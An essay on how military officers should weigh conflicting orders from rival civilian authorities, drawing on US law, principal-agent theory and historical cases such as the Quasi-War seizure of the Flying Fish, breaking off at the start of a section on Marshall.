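# Military obedience when civilian authorities issue conflicting orders

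## Civilian control and the ways in which orders can conflict

Military obedience is the duty of soldiers to carry out the orders of those with authority over them. In constitutional states, that authority ultimately rests with civilians. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide whether to use armed force and for what purpose, and officers carry out the decision. Under this rule, called civilian control, an officer knows whom to follow when a general and a president disagree. The rule is much less help when two civilian authorities, each with a legal claim on the same army, disagree. A president may order what a legislature has forbidden, a governor and a president may call on the same troops, or, in a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be commander in chief.

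Much of the standard teaching treats the civilians as a single body. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, in a 2021 article on civil-military relations that the National Defense University gives senior US officers to read, base civilian authority on elections, because voters choose politicians and can dismiss them but don't elect generals. Civilians therefore have a "right to be wrong". An officer may warn that a plan is foolish, but the civilian decides. Political scientists such as Feaver and Deborah Avant use terms borrowed from economics, calling the civilian a principal, who delegates a task, and the officer an agent, who carries it out. Officers on the university's course also discuss whether they could be caught between the executive, the legislature and the courts, and what they would do then.

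### Who may give an order

The chain of command is the line of people through which orders lawfully pass from the highest authority to those who carry them out. For US forces on operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command, it runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who direct operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyber warfare. Forces outside those commands answer to the secretary of defense through the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser, may pass orders along but does not command any forces.

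Congress established this chain of command in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983, in which the services and the regional commanders seemed unsure who was in charge. The president may depart from the chain, which applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", according to the statute as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Department of Defense. No member of Congress is part of the chain. Feaver and Kohn, in the National Defense University reader, go further and regard an order from any civilian except the president or the defense secretary as improper.

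### The oath and the duty to obey

US officers swear to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States" and to discharge the duties of their office faithfully. Enlisted members also swear to defend the Constitution, but they then promise to obey the orders of the president and of the officers above them, a promise the officers' oath omits. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Dan Maurer (2026), a retired Army lawyer who now teaches law, compares the two oaths. He quotes the retired general Mark Hertling, who considers the difference deliberate and says officers should judge the legality of an order before they pass it down.

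Some officers read their oath as a duty to refuse more than illegal orders. Joshua Braver spent six months observing a military college, and in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (2026) he describes an influential view, with support in Army doctrine, that officers should reject any order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". Braver thinks this view favours refusal too much. In his version, an officer should refuse only orders that are illegal or manifestly unethical, report the refusal at once and accept the risk of punishment.

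An officer's oath to defend the Constitution does not settle many disputes between the president and Congress, because the Constitution establishes both the president's command of the forces and the powers of Congress. Military criminal law also does not excuse disobedience on grounds of conscience.

That law is the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Congress enacted and which applies to US service members everywhere. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection for lawyers whose clients doubt an order, reprints the relevant parts. Under article 90, it is a crime to wilfully disobey the lawful command of a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty is death in time of war, and otherwise a dishonourable discharge and five years' confinement. Under article 92, breaching a general order or regulation carries up to two years' confinement,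 and failing to obey another lawful order carries up to six months. A soldier who merely forgets an order can be guilty under article 92, whereas article 90 requires intentional defiance.

Article 90 concerns commands from a commissioned officer, and the clause of article 92 on "other" orders concerns those from a member of the armed forces, but the president and the defense secretary are civilians. A general order that either of them publishes falls under article 92, but a personal order from the president to a general fits neither article well. *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Maurer, 2024) therefore argues that the code does not clearly limit disobedience of lawful orders from those two officials. This gap matters mostly to a few senior officers, since nearly everyone else receives a president's order through a military superior.

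Both articles cover only lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys bears the risk that it was. To be lawful, an order must come from someone with the authority to give it, serve a military purpose and respect the recipient's legal rights. A general order is unlawful if it is contrary to the Constitution, federal law or a lawful order from higher up. A military judge decides whether an order was lawful as a question of law, usually long after the soldier had to decide whether to obey it.

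The assumption does not extend to a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary understanding. A soldier must refuse such an order. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. In the standard case, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, although he pleaded superior orders. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, holding that orders excuse a subordinate unless the subordinate knew they were unlawful or a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. As Maurer points out, no article of the code makes failure to refuse an offence in itself. The soldier is instead punished for the crime committed by obeying, and cannot use superior orders as a defence.

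### Orders that are merely disputed

Few conflicts between civilian authorities involve orders as plainly illegal as those at My Lai. When a president and a legislature disagree about a deployment, lawyers on each side have an argument, and a sergeant of ordinary understanding cannot immediately tell who is right. US military courts have kept such disputes outside the duty to refuse illegal orders. In *United States v. Huet-Vaughn* (1995), which concerned an officer who had moral and religious objections to the Gulf War, the highest military court limited the duty to positive acts that are crimes and are so far outside a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". In 2001, the same court ruled against Michael New, a soldier who had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. New argued that the deployment itself was unconstitutional. The court treated that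 as a political question, which judges do not decide, and cited a civilian judge who had declined to rule on the Gulf deployment even though Congress and the president held inconsistent views of it. The Orders Project lists both decisions among its leading cases.

When an order is merely disputed, obeying it almost always carries less criminal risk than refusing it. If a judge later finds the order lawful, the soldier who refused it is guilty. If the judge finds it unlawful, the soldier who refused goes free after a trial, but the soldier who obeyed usually goes free too, since the illegality was not obvious. There is good reason for this, because an army could hardly deploy if every member ruled on whether the deployment was constitutional, and the Law of War Manual does not require subordinates to screen orders for doubtful points of law. But the same rule does little to stop soldiers from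 carrying out an unlawful order backed by a respectable legal memorandum.

Anthony Ghiotto (2024), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that service members lack the tools to judge whether a presidential order is lawful. Senior officers may be no better placed. Maurer, in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, imagines a general who is ordered to use troops at home and receives contradictory advice from the Justice and Defense Departments. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told congressional investigators in 2021 that the military executes lawful orders, and that deciding what is lawful involves "some judgment calls".

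Military courts have a doctrine for soldiers given two orders that cannot both be obeyed. In *United States v. Patton* (1969), an Army court held that prosecutors cannot charge a soldier with disobedience for choosing one of them. A defendant in 1988 who obeyed neither order and stayed in bed did not get this protection. The doctrine protects the soldier who chooses, but it does not rank the orders. It also applies only when there are two orders, and a conflict between a president and a legislature usually involves only one.

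### How the US Constitution divides military power

Under Article II, the president is commander in chief of the Army and Navy, and of the state militias when they are in federal service. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft constitution in *The Federalist*, described this as the "supreme command and direction" of the forces, the job of a first general and admiral. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and pay for armies, maintain a navy, and make rules for the government of the forces, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the legislature's authority explains. Congress cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time, so every Congress has to decide again whether to pay for one.

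The states share control of the militia with the federal government. They appoint its officers and train its members under the discipline that Congress prescribes. The modern militia is the National Guard, whose members enlist in a state force and a federal one at the same time. When they are ordered to federal active duty, which is called federalisation, they leave their state status and move from the governor's command to the president's. A governor and a president can therefore both claim command of the same soldier, and whose claim is good depends on whether the federalisation order is legally valid.

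It is much harder to say where command ends and rule-making begins. Chief Justice Salmon Chase tried to draw the line in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), writing that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". That leaves open whether a limit on troop numbers, for example, is a rule or an interference, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the line has proved elusive.

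The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the president's authority cites decisions that support different views of that authority. In *Talbot v. Seeman* (1801), the Supreme Court placed the whole war power in Congress. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), it upheld, by five votes to four, Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, which he had begun while Congress was out of session. One can roughly reconcile the decisions by noting that presidents have had the most room to act where Congress was silent and the least where it had legislated on the specific question.

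John Yoo (2009), in *Administration of War*, argues for a single commander because conflicting orders from different commanders, or even ambiguity, can bring disaster in war. He finds civilian control in the text of the Constitution only in the clause that makes the president commander in chief. Taken strictly, that would make civilian control nearly the same as presidential control. Feaver and Kohn, in the article that the National Defense University assigns, locate it instead in the whole structure of government, including each branch's powers and their limits. Their reading fits the text better, because Congress's power to make rules for the forces would serve no purpose if an officer could treat only the president's wishes as civilian authority. Yoo is still right that troops in the field need one source of orders, and they generally have one.

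In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the ministers who direct the armed forces hold office only while they keep the confidence of the elected chamber. A parliament that objects strongly enough can bring down the government, so officers are less likely to face a lasting conflict between the two.

### Orders, rules and rival voices

A legislature usually acts through laws, votes and money, and seldom gives orders to troops. Congress has at times withheld funds for reducing US forces in a region below a set level. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must withdraw forces from hostilities after sixty days unless Congress authorises their use. In 2025 the Trump administration began air strikes on boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration reportedly took the position that the sixty-day limit did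 not apply, partly because the strikes put no US troops at risk. A service member told to launch such a strike has an order from a superior officer and no contrary order from Congress, only a statute that the government's own lawyers say does not apply.

Many conflicts between civilian authorities are therefore between an order and a rule, and the officer has to interpret the rule to determine whether the two conflict. Sometimes the legislature's wishes do not become a rule. In 2020 both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution directing an end to the use of force against Iran, but President Trump vetoed it, so officers had no new law to follow. Individual legislators cannot command soldiers, though service members may write to them without interference from superiors, and legislators may give an opinion on the law. Six of them did so in November 2025, when they urged troops to refuse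 illegal orders.

Conflicts over whom to obey take five main forms:

- An order may go against a statute. In 1799 the US Navy had presidential orders to seize American ships sailing to or from French ports, when Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships bound for them.
- An order may go against a legislative vote. In December 2024 South Korean troops entered the National Assembly under President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, while members inside voted to end it.
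- A national executive may oppose a regional one. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock high school, and President Dwight Eisenhower took that Guard under federal command.
- Rival claimants may each assert that they hold the same office. In Moscow in 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, whose members then recognised the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, as acting president.
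- An official may interpose, which means stepping between a leader's order and its execution without clear legal authority. In August 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from President Richard Nixon.

One of these forms of conflict can turn into another, as in Moscow, where a dispute over the president's power to dissolve parliament became within hours a dispute over who was president. This changes the question for an officer from whether the commander has exceeded the law to whether the person giving the order is the commander at all. US military law makes a similar distinction, though only in a limited way. A judge ordinarily decides whether an order was lawful, but the official commentary on the Manual for Courts-Martial, reprinted by The Orders Project, allows for a possible exception when the only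 issue is whether the person who gave the order actually held a certain position at the time.

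## How agency theory explains obedience to one master and to two

Soldiers in stable democracies almost always obey civilians who could not force them to. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that officers obey if civilians leave them free to run military affairs, an arrangement he called objective control. Baker describes it as a kind of exchange in *Agency Theory*, an article on whether American ideas about civilian control suit African states. Elected leaders make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy. Officers accept the limits of their competence, and in return the leaders respect an area in which officers decide for themselves. Under the opposite approach, which Huntington called subjective control, civilians intrude on that area. He expected this to lead to failure in battle.

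This exchange depends on officers knowing which civilians to obey. Huntington writes that they stand ready to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", but this does not specify which group to serve when two have secured it. His theory is also somewhat circular, because it explains obedience by professionalism and then treats voluntary obedience as the mark of a professional. Baker thinks the theory may avoid this circularity if it is read as saying that officers submit in exchange for something they want.

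The Cold War was a bigger problem for Huntington's theory. He believed that a liberal society could not sustain a long military rivalry, and that the United States would have to become conservative to survive. Peter Feaver pointed out in *Armed Servants* (2003) that American society instead became more individualistic, expanded its welfare system and extended the rights that courts protect. Civilians also did not keep their side of the exchange. According to Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, an essay that draws on Feaver's book, civilians habitually intruded on military business, and the officer corps became more political. Yet the generals mostly did as they were told. If officers obeyed only in return for autonomy, four decades of intrusion should have led to far more disobedience.

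The main alternative to Huntington came from the sociologist Morris Janowitz, who expected officers to obey because they shared the values of the society they served. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, found neither theory attractive after the Cold War. Both depend on officers submitting voluntarily, so neither explains much about how civilians control the military from day to day.

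### Feaver's model, move by move

Feaver's agency theory treats civilian control as a game between a civilian principal and a military agent who may want something else. He assumed that officers care about their autonomy, their honour and policy, especially policy that risks soldiers' lives.

Civilians move first by deciding how closely to monitor the military. They can promote officers who share their views and otherwise leave them alone. They can rely on "fire alarms", outsiders such as reporters, think tanks and rival services who will complain if something is wrong. More intrusive methods include "police patrols", Feaver's term for regular audits, hearings and compulsory reports. The most intrusive is to take back decisions they had delegated. Close monitoring takes time and staff. Because officers dislike it, civilians can offer lighter oversight as a reward.

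The military then either works, doing what the civilians want as fully as it can, or shirks, pursuing its own preferences instead. Shirking includes disobedience, slow compliance, leaks to the press and inflated estimates of the troops a mission would need. Baker compares civilians to a car owner whose mechanic knows what is wrong with the engine and earns more from the expensive repair. Feaver also counted as shirking any behaviour that weakens civilian supremacy in the long run, even if the military carries out every order.

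Civilians move last, deciding whether to punish any shirking they discover. Most economic models of employers and employees assume that punishment follows automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption because soldiers have weapons and often enjoy more public respect than politicians. Civilians can cut a budget, tighten oversight, rebuke a general in public, force a retirement at reduced rank or bring a court-martial, but a general may reasonably doubt that they will dare to use these punishments.

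Yoo lists what determines the expected cost of shirking: the chance that civilians discover it, the chance that they then punish it, and the size of the punishment. In simplified form, then, the military works when

G < d × p × S

where G is what the military gains by getting its own way, d is the chance of detection, p is the chance of punishment after detection, and S is the cost of the punishment to the military. This is a simplification of Feaver's model, which also includes what watching and punishing cost the civilians.

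Suppose a president wants to send a small force abroad and the army would rather send a large one or none. The general in charge can pad the estimate of the troops needed. Assume the army gains 20 points from the padding and loses 100 if punished. Under light oversight, the president has a 30 per cent chance of spotting the padding and, once it is spotted, a 50 per cent chance of punishing it. The expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 points, which is less than 20, so the general pads the estimate. If the president assigns civilian analysts to check the plan, the chance of detection rises to 80 per cent and the expected punishment to 40 points, so the general gives an honest figure.

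The analysts are worth having if the president loses 10 points by using them and would lose 25 from a padded plan. If using them would lose the president 30 points, it is better to accept the padding. The analysts are also much less useful against a general whom the president is afraid to punish. If the general is a national hero and the chance of punishment falls to 20 per cent, the expected punishment is only 16 points even with the analysts, so the general shirks although the president will probably find out.

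### The Cold War and the 1990s

In Feaver's explanation of the Cold War, officers were in a position like that of the general who faces both the analysts and a president willing to punish. As Owens summarises the argument, civilians and officers often wanted different things, but intrusive monitoring was fairly easy and officers thought punishment likely. They had seen Harry Truman, an unpopular president, dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, a hero, for publicly opposing the decision to limit the war in Korea. After that, other generals could not count on their reputations to protect them.

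MacArthur defended his conduct on more than strategic grounds. After his dismissal, according to Yoo, he questioned whether officers owed their first loyalty to people who "temporarily exercise the authority of the executive branch" or to the country and its Constitution. Under agency theory, his conduct counts as shirking that was punished, but the theory has no way to address the question he raised.

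On Feaver's reading, civilians still monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but the military shirked. Their preferences had moved further apart after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Goldwater-Nichols Act had given the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more power, and the chairman, Colin Powell, was popular and politically skilled. President Bill Clinton's uneasy relations with the forces made punishment unlikely. When Clinton moved to let gay people serve openly, Powell publicly opposed the change, officers lobbied Congress against it, and Clinton gave way. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) uses MacArthur under Truman and Powell under Clinton as two clear cases of insubordination to work out when civilians punish.

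Figures from the political scientist Michael Desch fit this account. Yoo reports that Desch found civilians prevailed in almost all of 75 disputes with the military between 1938 and 1997, but the military won seven or eight of the twelve that followed the Cold War. However, these figures don't measure shirking, since a general who prevails by persuading a president has not shirked. They also fit Desch's own theory that civilian control weakens when the foreign threat recedes.

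Agency theory is fairly easy to fit to events afterwards. Because the officer corps had become increasingly Republican, Yoo takes the theory to predict more friction under Democratic presidents, but admits that it would not have predicted the high level of conflict under George W. Bush. Swain's *About Face* uses principal-agent theory to argue that shirking is more likely under Republicans. Both applications can be reasonable, because the theory identifies which quantities matter but not how to measure them. It is more useful for explaining why an officer's behaviour changes with oversight or the threat of punishment than for forecasting which administrations will have trouble.

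### The right to be wrong

Agency theory describes what officers have reason to do. Feaver's view that civilians have a "right to be wrong" because voters elect them is a claim about what officers ought to do, and it doesn't follow from the model. He accepted the implication that officers should fight even a foolish war once civilians have decided on it, preferring "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking".

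An obvious objection to giving civilians the right to be wrong is that foolish wars kill people. Yoo accepts that shirking may sometimes serve national security better than obedience, if the military's preferences are in fact superior, but only by reducing civilian control. An army that obeys only when it agrees has in effect taken over the decision. This is a strong argument for obedience when a general disagrees with a civilian. It is much weaker when another elected body has reached the opposite conclusion from that civilian, because both then have the right to be wrong and the general can't obey both.

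### A second principal

Feaver treated the government as a single principal, although his account of the 1990s included disagreement between the president and Congress over security policy. Deborah Avant made that disagreement central to her explanation. In an essay in Vincent Davis's edited collection *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future* (1996), she addressed the complaint that American generals had become too reluctant to fight small wars and were imposing that reluctance on civilians.

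Avant argued that presidents and members of Congress often want different things from the military because they answer to different voters. Even when they agree on the goal, they may distrust each other's methods of supervision. In the 1960s many members of Congress accepted President John F. Kennedy's call for forces that could fight limited wars but disliked the way his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, oversaw the services. The Army used the disagreement to interpret Kennedy's wishes on counterinsurgency more freely.

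She expected such divisions to give officers more influence, because they can side with whichever civilians are closer to their own view and play one branch against the other. She also expected divisions to make officers cautious. Officers in the 1990s had to plan for operations in dangerous places, without casualties and on a shrinking budget. A plan that met all these demands might not exist, and neglecting any one would anger somebody in Congress or the administration. A prudent officer therefore writes a conservative plan that mentions everyone's concerns, so that nobody can assign the blame later.

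Avant's evidence came from Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, where she found that military advice tended to become public only after Congress had openly disagreed with the president. Military advice did not drive policy in any of these cases, and civilians eventually used force in Bosnia and Haiti despite the generals' reservations. But most of the senior officers wanted to stay out anyway, so it is hard to tell whether they were using Congress as cover to avoid a war or truly feared angering both branches, since either motive would lead to the same advice. A better test would be a military that wanted to intervene when Congress did not. Avant mentions a possible example, the Air Force chief of staff Merrill McPeak, who supported using force in Bosnia, but does not pursue the case.

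Avant replied that the American system exists partly to keep civilians from exercising the "right to be wrong" too easily. A parliamentary government can act quickly, but with a greater risk of error. The framers of the US Constitution divided power because they worried more about rash civilians than about slow ones. Avant concluded that when the two branches disagree and the military stalls, "the system is working as intended". In her view, those who want bolder generals should first build agreement among civilians. She added that Vietnam had shown the harm in starting a war that the country would not sustain.

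This argument is persuasive for advice, which officers owe to both branches and which binds no one, but less persuasive for orders. If Congress has not yet decided, a general who delays a lawful presidential order because Congress might object is acting on a disagreement that has not become law. The framers gave Congress votes and control of funding to slow a president down, but they gave generals no separate power to do so.

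Yoo starts from the same division of power and sees it as a weakness that the military exploits. He argues that an agent facing closer supervision will try to split the principal, because civilians who disagree find it harder to settle on a policy, monitor how it is carried out and punish departures from it. His main example is the military's own lawyers, the judge advocates, whose resistance he had analysed in Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush ordered trials of suspected terrorists before military commissions, and some judge advocates opposed the rules. In 2006 several testified to Congress that withholding classified evidence from a defendant would violate the Geneva Conventions, while the Justice Department's witness testified that it would not. Others, appointed by the military to defend detainees,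 sued the administration in federal court.

Calling this shirking assumes that the president was the only principal. Congress was writing the law on military commissions and needed to hear from officers who disagreed with the administration. The lawyers who sued were representing clients the military had assigned them. The Supreme Court held that same year that the president's commissions had to meet the standards of the Geneva Conventions' Common Article 3, though Congress then passed a law close to what the administration wanted. Yoo had served in Bush's Justice Department and defended the policies in question, so he was not a neutral judge of the lawyers' conduct. Their conduct certainly weakened the president's control, but whether it weakened civilian control depends on whether officers must also obey Congress and the courts.

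Yoo proposes dividing the agent as well, by having the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines compete to offer plans. Civilians could then choose the plan closest to their own wishes and reward the service that proposed it. But a service competing for money has reasons to exaggerate. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, writes that an economist would expect an Army chief who wants a larger budget to argue for destroying a target with artillery even where a cruise missile was cheaper. Yoo also concedes that rival services would have more chances to find allies on congressional committees, which is the problem he set out to solve.

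### Harnly's three tests

Marie Harnly, an Air Force officer, tested the claim that divided civilians leave the military freer. Her *More Isn't Always Better* (2024) examines three Air Force disputes in which the president and Congress began on different sides. Two of them, over retiring the A-10 attack aircraft and creating the Space Force, looked as if they might contradict the theory. The third, over ending the ban on women flying in combat, looked as if it might support the theory. All three came after the Goldwater-Nichols Act, so the structure of the Defense Department was much the same, but the presidents, Congresses and Air Force leaders differed.

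*More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021), an article on the same research, describes how Harnly judged autonomy. Before a decision, the Air Force had more autonomy the closer the chosen policy came to its recommendation. After a decision, it had more if the policy was vague, distant in time, short-lived or hard to enforce. She took these four attributes from Jeffrey Donnithorne, another Air Force officer, who had argued that advising on a policy and carrying it out are different stages with different kinds of bargaining. The prevailing theory implied that the Air Force would gain autonomy at both stages.

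In 2013 the Air Force had to absorb large budget cuts and proposed to retire its whole A-10 fleet, expecting to save $4.2 billion by 2019. President Barack Obama's administration agreed. Thirty-three members of Congress, most of them with Air Force bases in their states or districts, wrote to the Pentagon to object, and Congress then prohibited the retirement. The ban was specific, took effect at once and was easy to enforce through the budget, and Congress had repeated it for eight years by the time Harnly wrote. The president's support made no difference because the decision was about money, which Congress controlled.

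The sides were initially reversed in the creation of the Space Force. The Air Force and most of Congress wanted to keep space operations inside the Air Force, while President Donald Trump wanted a separate service. Trump needed a law to create one, but on his own authority he created a combatant command for space in December 2018 and, two months later, ordered the Pentagon to draft a proposal. Congress changed its position and passed the law in December 2019. The Air Force lost the argument, but it had wide freedom in carrying out the law, which gave little detail on how to build the new service and set many of its deadlines years ahead.

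Congress repealed the statutory ban on women flying combat missions in 1991, but the Defense Department kept them out of combat cockpits until 1993. Harnly included this dispute because she considered it the most likely of her three cases to show a military gaining autonomy from divided civilians. Across all three, she found that the Air Force did not reliably gain autonomy when its principals disagreed. The outcome depended more on whether one branch had sole authority over the question, on local interests and party differences, and on the strength of the coalitions on each side. She also found one instance in which the Air Force preferred less freedom in carrying out a policy. This fits poorly with a theory in which agents want autonomy, but it makes sense if a precise instruction also protects an officer from blame.

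Harnly's results show that division between civilian principals does not always free the military. We cannot tell from them how often it does, because she chose two of the three cases for seeming to be exceptions. The Space Force is also an imperfect test, because Congress and the president had stopped disagreeing by the time the law passed. None of the disputes required an officer to choose between obeying and disobeying on a given day. The A-10 case is the most useful for understanding conflicting orders, because it shows that one principal's support helped the military little when the other had the power to decide.

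### Two opposed orders

The earlier example can include a second principal, again with figures invented for illustration. Suppose the president orders a general to keep troops in a foreign country, but Congress has passed a law requiring their withdrawal. The president has a 90 per cent chance of noticing defiance and a 50 per cent chance of punishing it, with a penalty of 100 points, so the expected penalty for defying the president is 45 points. Congress learns less about what happens abroad and finds it harder to agree on a penalty, so it has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and a 20 per cent chance of punishing. If the penalty is the same, the expected penalty for defying Congress is 10 points. A general with no preference between the policies would therefore keep the troops in place, and only one who valued withdrawal at more than 35 points above staying would bring them home.

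Now suppose an election gives Congress an angry majority. Congress summons the general to regular hearings, and the Senate, which must approve promotions, threatens to block the general's next one. If the chance that Congress notices defiance rises to 90 per cent and the chance that it punishes it rises to 60 per cent, the expected penalty for defying Congress is 54, which is higher than the expected penalty for defying the president.

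A general can also stall, for instance by asking for more legal advice or preparing a withdrawal that will take a year. Suppose each principal treats stalling as a lesser offence, with a penalty of 40 points instead of 100 and the same chances of detection and punishment. The expected penalties for the three courses are then as follows.

| | Keep the troops there | Withdraw them | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
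| Congress unlikely to punish | 10 | 45 | 22 |
| Congress likely to punish | 54 | 45 | about 40 |

The general obeys the president when only the president poses a threat, but stalls when both principals do. This is the caution that Avant described, and explaining it here doesn't require assuming that the general dislikes the mission. If both principals punished delay as severely as defiance, the general would have to choose between them rather than stall.

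Real officers would also have to guess which side will win, since a principal who loses office can no longer punish them. South Korean commanders who carried out the martial-law order of December 2024 were later punished, and their case is a test of how far such guesses determine what officers do.

Congress had passed its statute before the election, and the statute was equally valid in both rows of the table, whether Congress was weak or strong. Only the general's exposure to punishment changed. If a faction of colonels with no legal authority took Congress's place, the same figures would give the same result. Agency theory can therefore explain why an officer obeyed one authority and not another, but only a constitution, a statute or a court can establish which of them was entitled to obedience.

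The terms "working" and "shirking" also become unreliable when there are two principals. A general who withdraws the troops is working for Congress but shirking towards the president, and one who keeps them there does the opposite. Calling either general a shirker without further explanation assumes that one principal comes first.

Feaver limited his theory to countries where the military sees itself as the civilians' agent and accepts their right to punish it. Baker argues that the model also applies where coups are a real danger, because a weak civilian government may rely on its neighbours to punish the military, as when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup. He is probably right that the threat of intervention affects soldiers' calculations. But Feaver's restriction points to a problem when rivals claim the same office, because officers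 may fully accept civilians' right to punish them without knowing which civilians hold that right.

Most agency models also assume that the danger is too little loyalty. *Generalized Agency Problems*, a paper on loyalty in organisations, contrasts this with research in social psychology, much of it following Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which the danger is too much loyalty. People can take deep satisfaction in serving a legitimate authority, and loyal soldiers have committed atrocities under orders. In a model where every departure from a principal's wishes counts as shirking, refusing to carry out a massacre falls in the same category as padding a troop estimate.

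### Officers with principles

Many officers would reject the picture of a general adding up penalties. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) reports a similar objection from the political scientist John DiIulio, who argued that in many public agencies that perform well, people work hard because of norms and shared habits, and economic incentives explain little of their effort. An army seems to be a good example, since soldiers are expected to risk death for modest pay.

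Feaver replied that the model can already account for this. He assumed that officers want honour, among other things, and that this reduces what they gain by shirking. In the first example above, a general who would feel 10 points' worth of dishonour at padding an estimate has only 10 points left to gain from it. The expected punishment under light oversight was 15, so this general gives an honest figure even without analysts. This defence works, but unless researchers can measure honour independently, they can explain any act of obedience by supposing that there was enough of it.

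Donnithorne (2010) examined where officers' preferences come from and proposed that each service's culture shapes what it wants. He described the study as a test within agency theory, not of the theory itself. In *Principled Agents* (2017), he developed this idea into his own framework, arguing that the four services tend to act on principle and interpret unclear policies through their beliefs about their purpose. On this view, an officer who falls short of a vague or impossible instruction has not necessarily shirked. Donnithorne assumes that a service will comply, so he thinks it is usually more useful to ask how it will do so.

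Jim Golby, an Army strategist who had advised both a vice-president and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that last assumption. In *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, his review of Donnithorne's book for The Strategy Bridge, he pointed out that senior officers sometimes do want to avoid missions they consider unwise. He praised the idea that officers bargain in advance over "implementation slack", the freedom they will have in carrying out a decision, but he found the evidence thin. Both of Donnithorne's case studies concerned the creation of new joint structures, and neither came from after the Goldwater-Nichols Act reduced the power of the separate services. Golby also observed that an officer who acts on principle may have the wrong principles.

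Norms probably explain more of everyday obedience than punishment does, since few officers come close to a court-martial for defying a president. But norms explain less when civilians disagree, because a norm of obeying civilian authority supports the president's order and the act of Congress equally. Service culture may then influence which one an officer obeys, because an officer whose training stressed loyalty to the commander in chief will see the conflict differently from one whose training stressed the oath to the Constitution. Either officer could be acting on principle, and a court might later find that either had broken the law.

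## Acts of Congress against presidential orders: Captain Little in 1799 and General Grant in 1867

In December 1799 Captain George Little of the US Navy obeyed an order that went further than the act of Congress it was based on, and the courts held him personally liable. As in the war powers dispute of 2026, the order conflicted with a statute rather than with an order from another superior.

The United States was then fighting the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval war with France, and Congress kept close control of it. *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (Barron and Lederman, 2008) traces a series of acts that widened the fighting. In May 1798 Congress allowed the navy to take French armed ships that had attacked American vessels or were hovering off the coast to attack them. In July it extended this to any French armed ship on the high seas. President John Adams could not have sent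 an army to France under these acts. In an 1800 case, Justice Samuel Chase took the view that Adams could not even have ordered the capture of a French warship lying in a French port.

### "Bound to" and "bound to or from"

Congress also wanted to stop Americans trading with the French. The act of 9 February 1799, printed in the *Acts of the Fifth Congress of the United States*, prohibited ships owned or hired by US residents from going to French ports, on pain of forfeiting ship and cargo. Section 5 allowed the president to instruct naval commanders to stop and examine American ships suspected of the trade. If a ship was found to be "bound or sailing to" a French port, the commander had to seize it.

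Section 5 did not mention ships sailing from French ports. Congress had considered such ships, since section 6 of the same act covered American-owned ships "coming from" French territory, but that section applied only once they had reached a port in the United States. This left an obvious gap, because a merchant who entered a French harbour unseen was safe from the navy on the way out.

The secretary of the navy, Benjamin Stoddert, sent his captains a copy of the act with a covering letter. The letter told them to treat section 5 as part of their instructions and to make sure that American ships sailing under Danish or other foreign papers, "and bound to or from French ports", did not escape. The words "or from" extended the order to ships leaving French ports, which the act did not cover. Little had both texts and could have noticed the difference. But the letter came from the department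 that enforced the act, and it read like an explanation of what the act required.

On 2 December 1799 Little's frigate, the *Boston*, captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from Jérémie, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, to the Danish island of St Thomas. Little suspected that it was an American ship carrying Danish papers, the trick the letter described, and sent it to Boston for a court to condemn. The ship was Danish, and its cargo belonged to Danes and other neutrals.

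The district judge returned the ship and cargo to the owner but refused damages, because Little had good reason to think the vessel American. The circuit court awarded damages because the *Flying Fish* had been sailing from a French port, so Little could not lawfully have seized it even if it had been American.

### Marshall changes his mind

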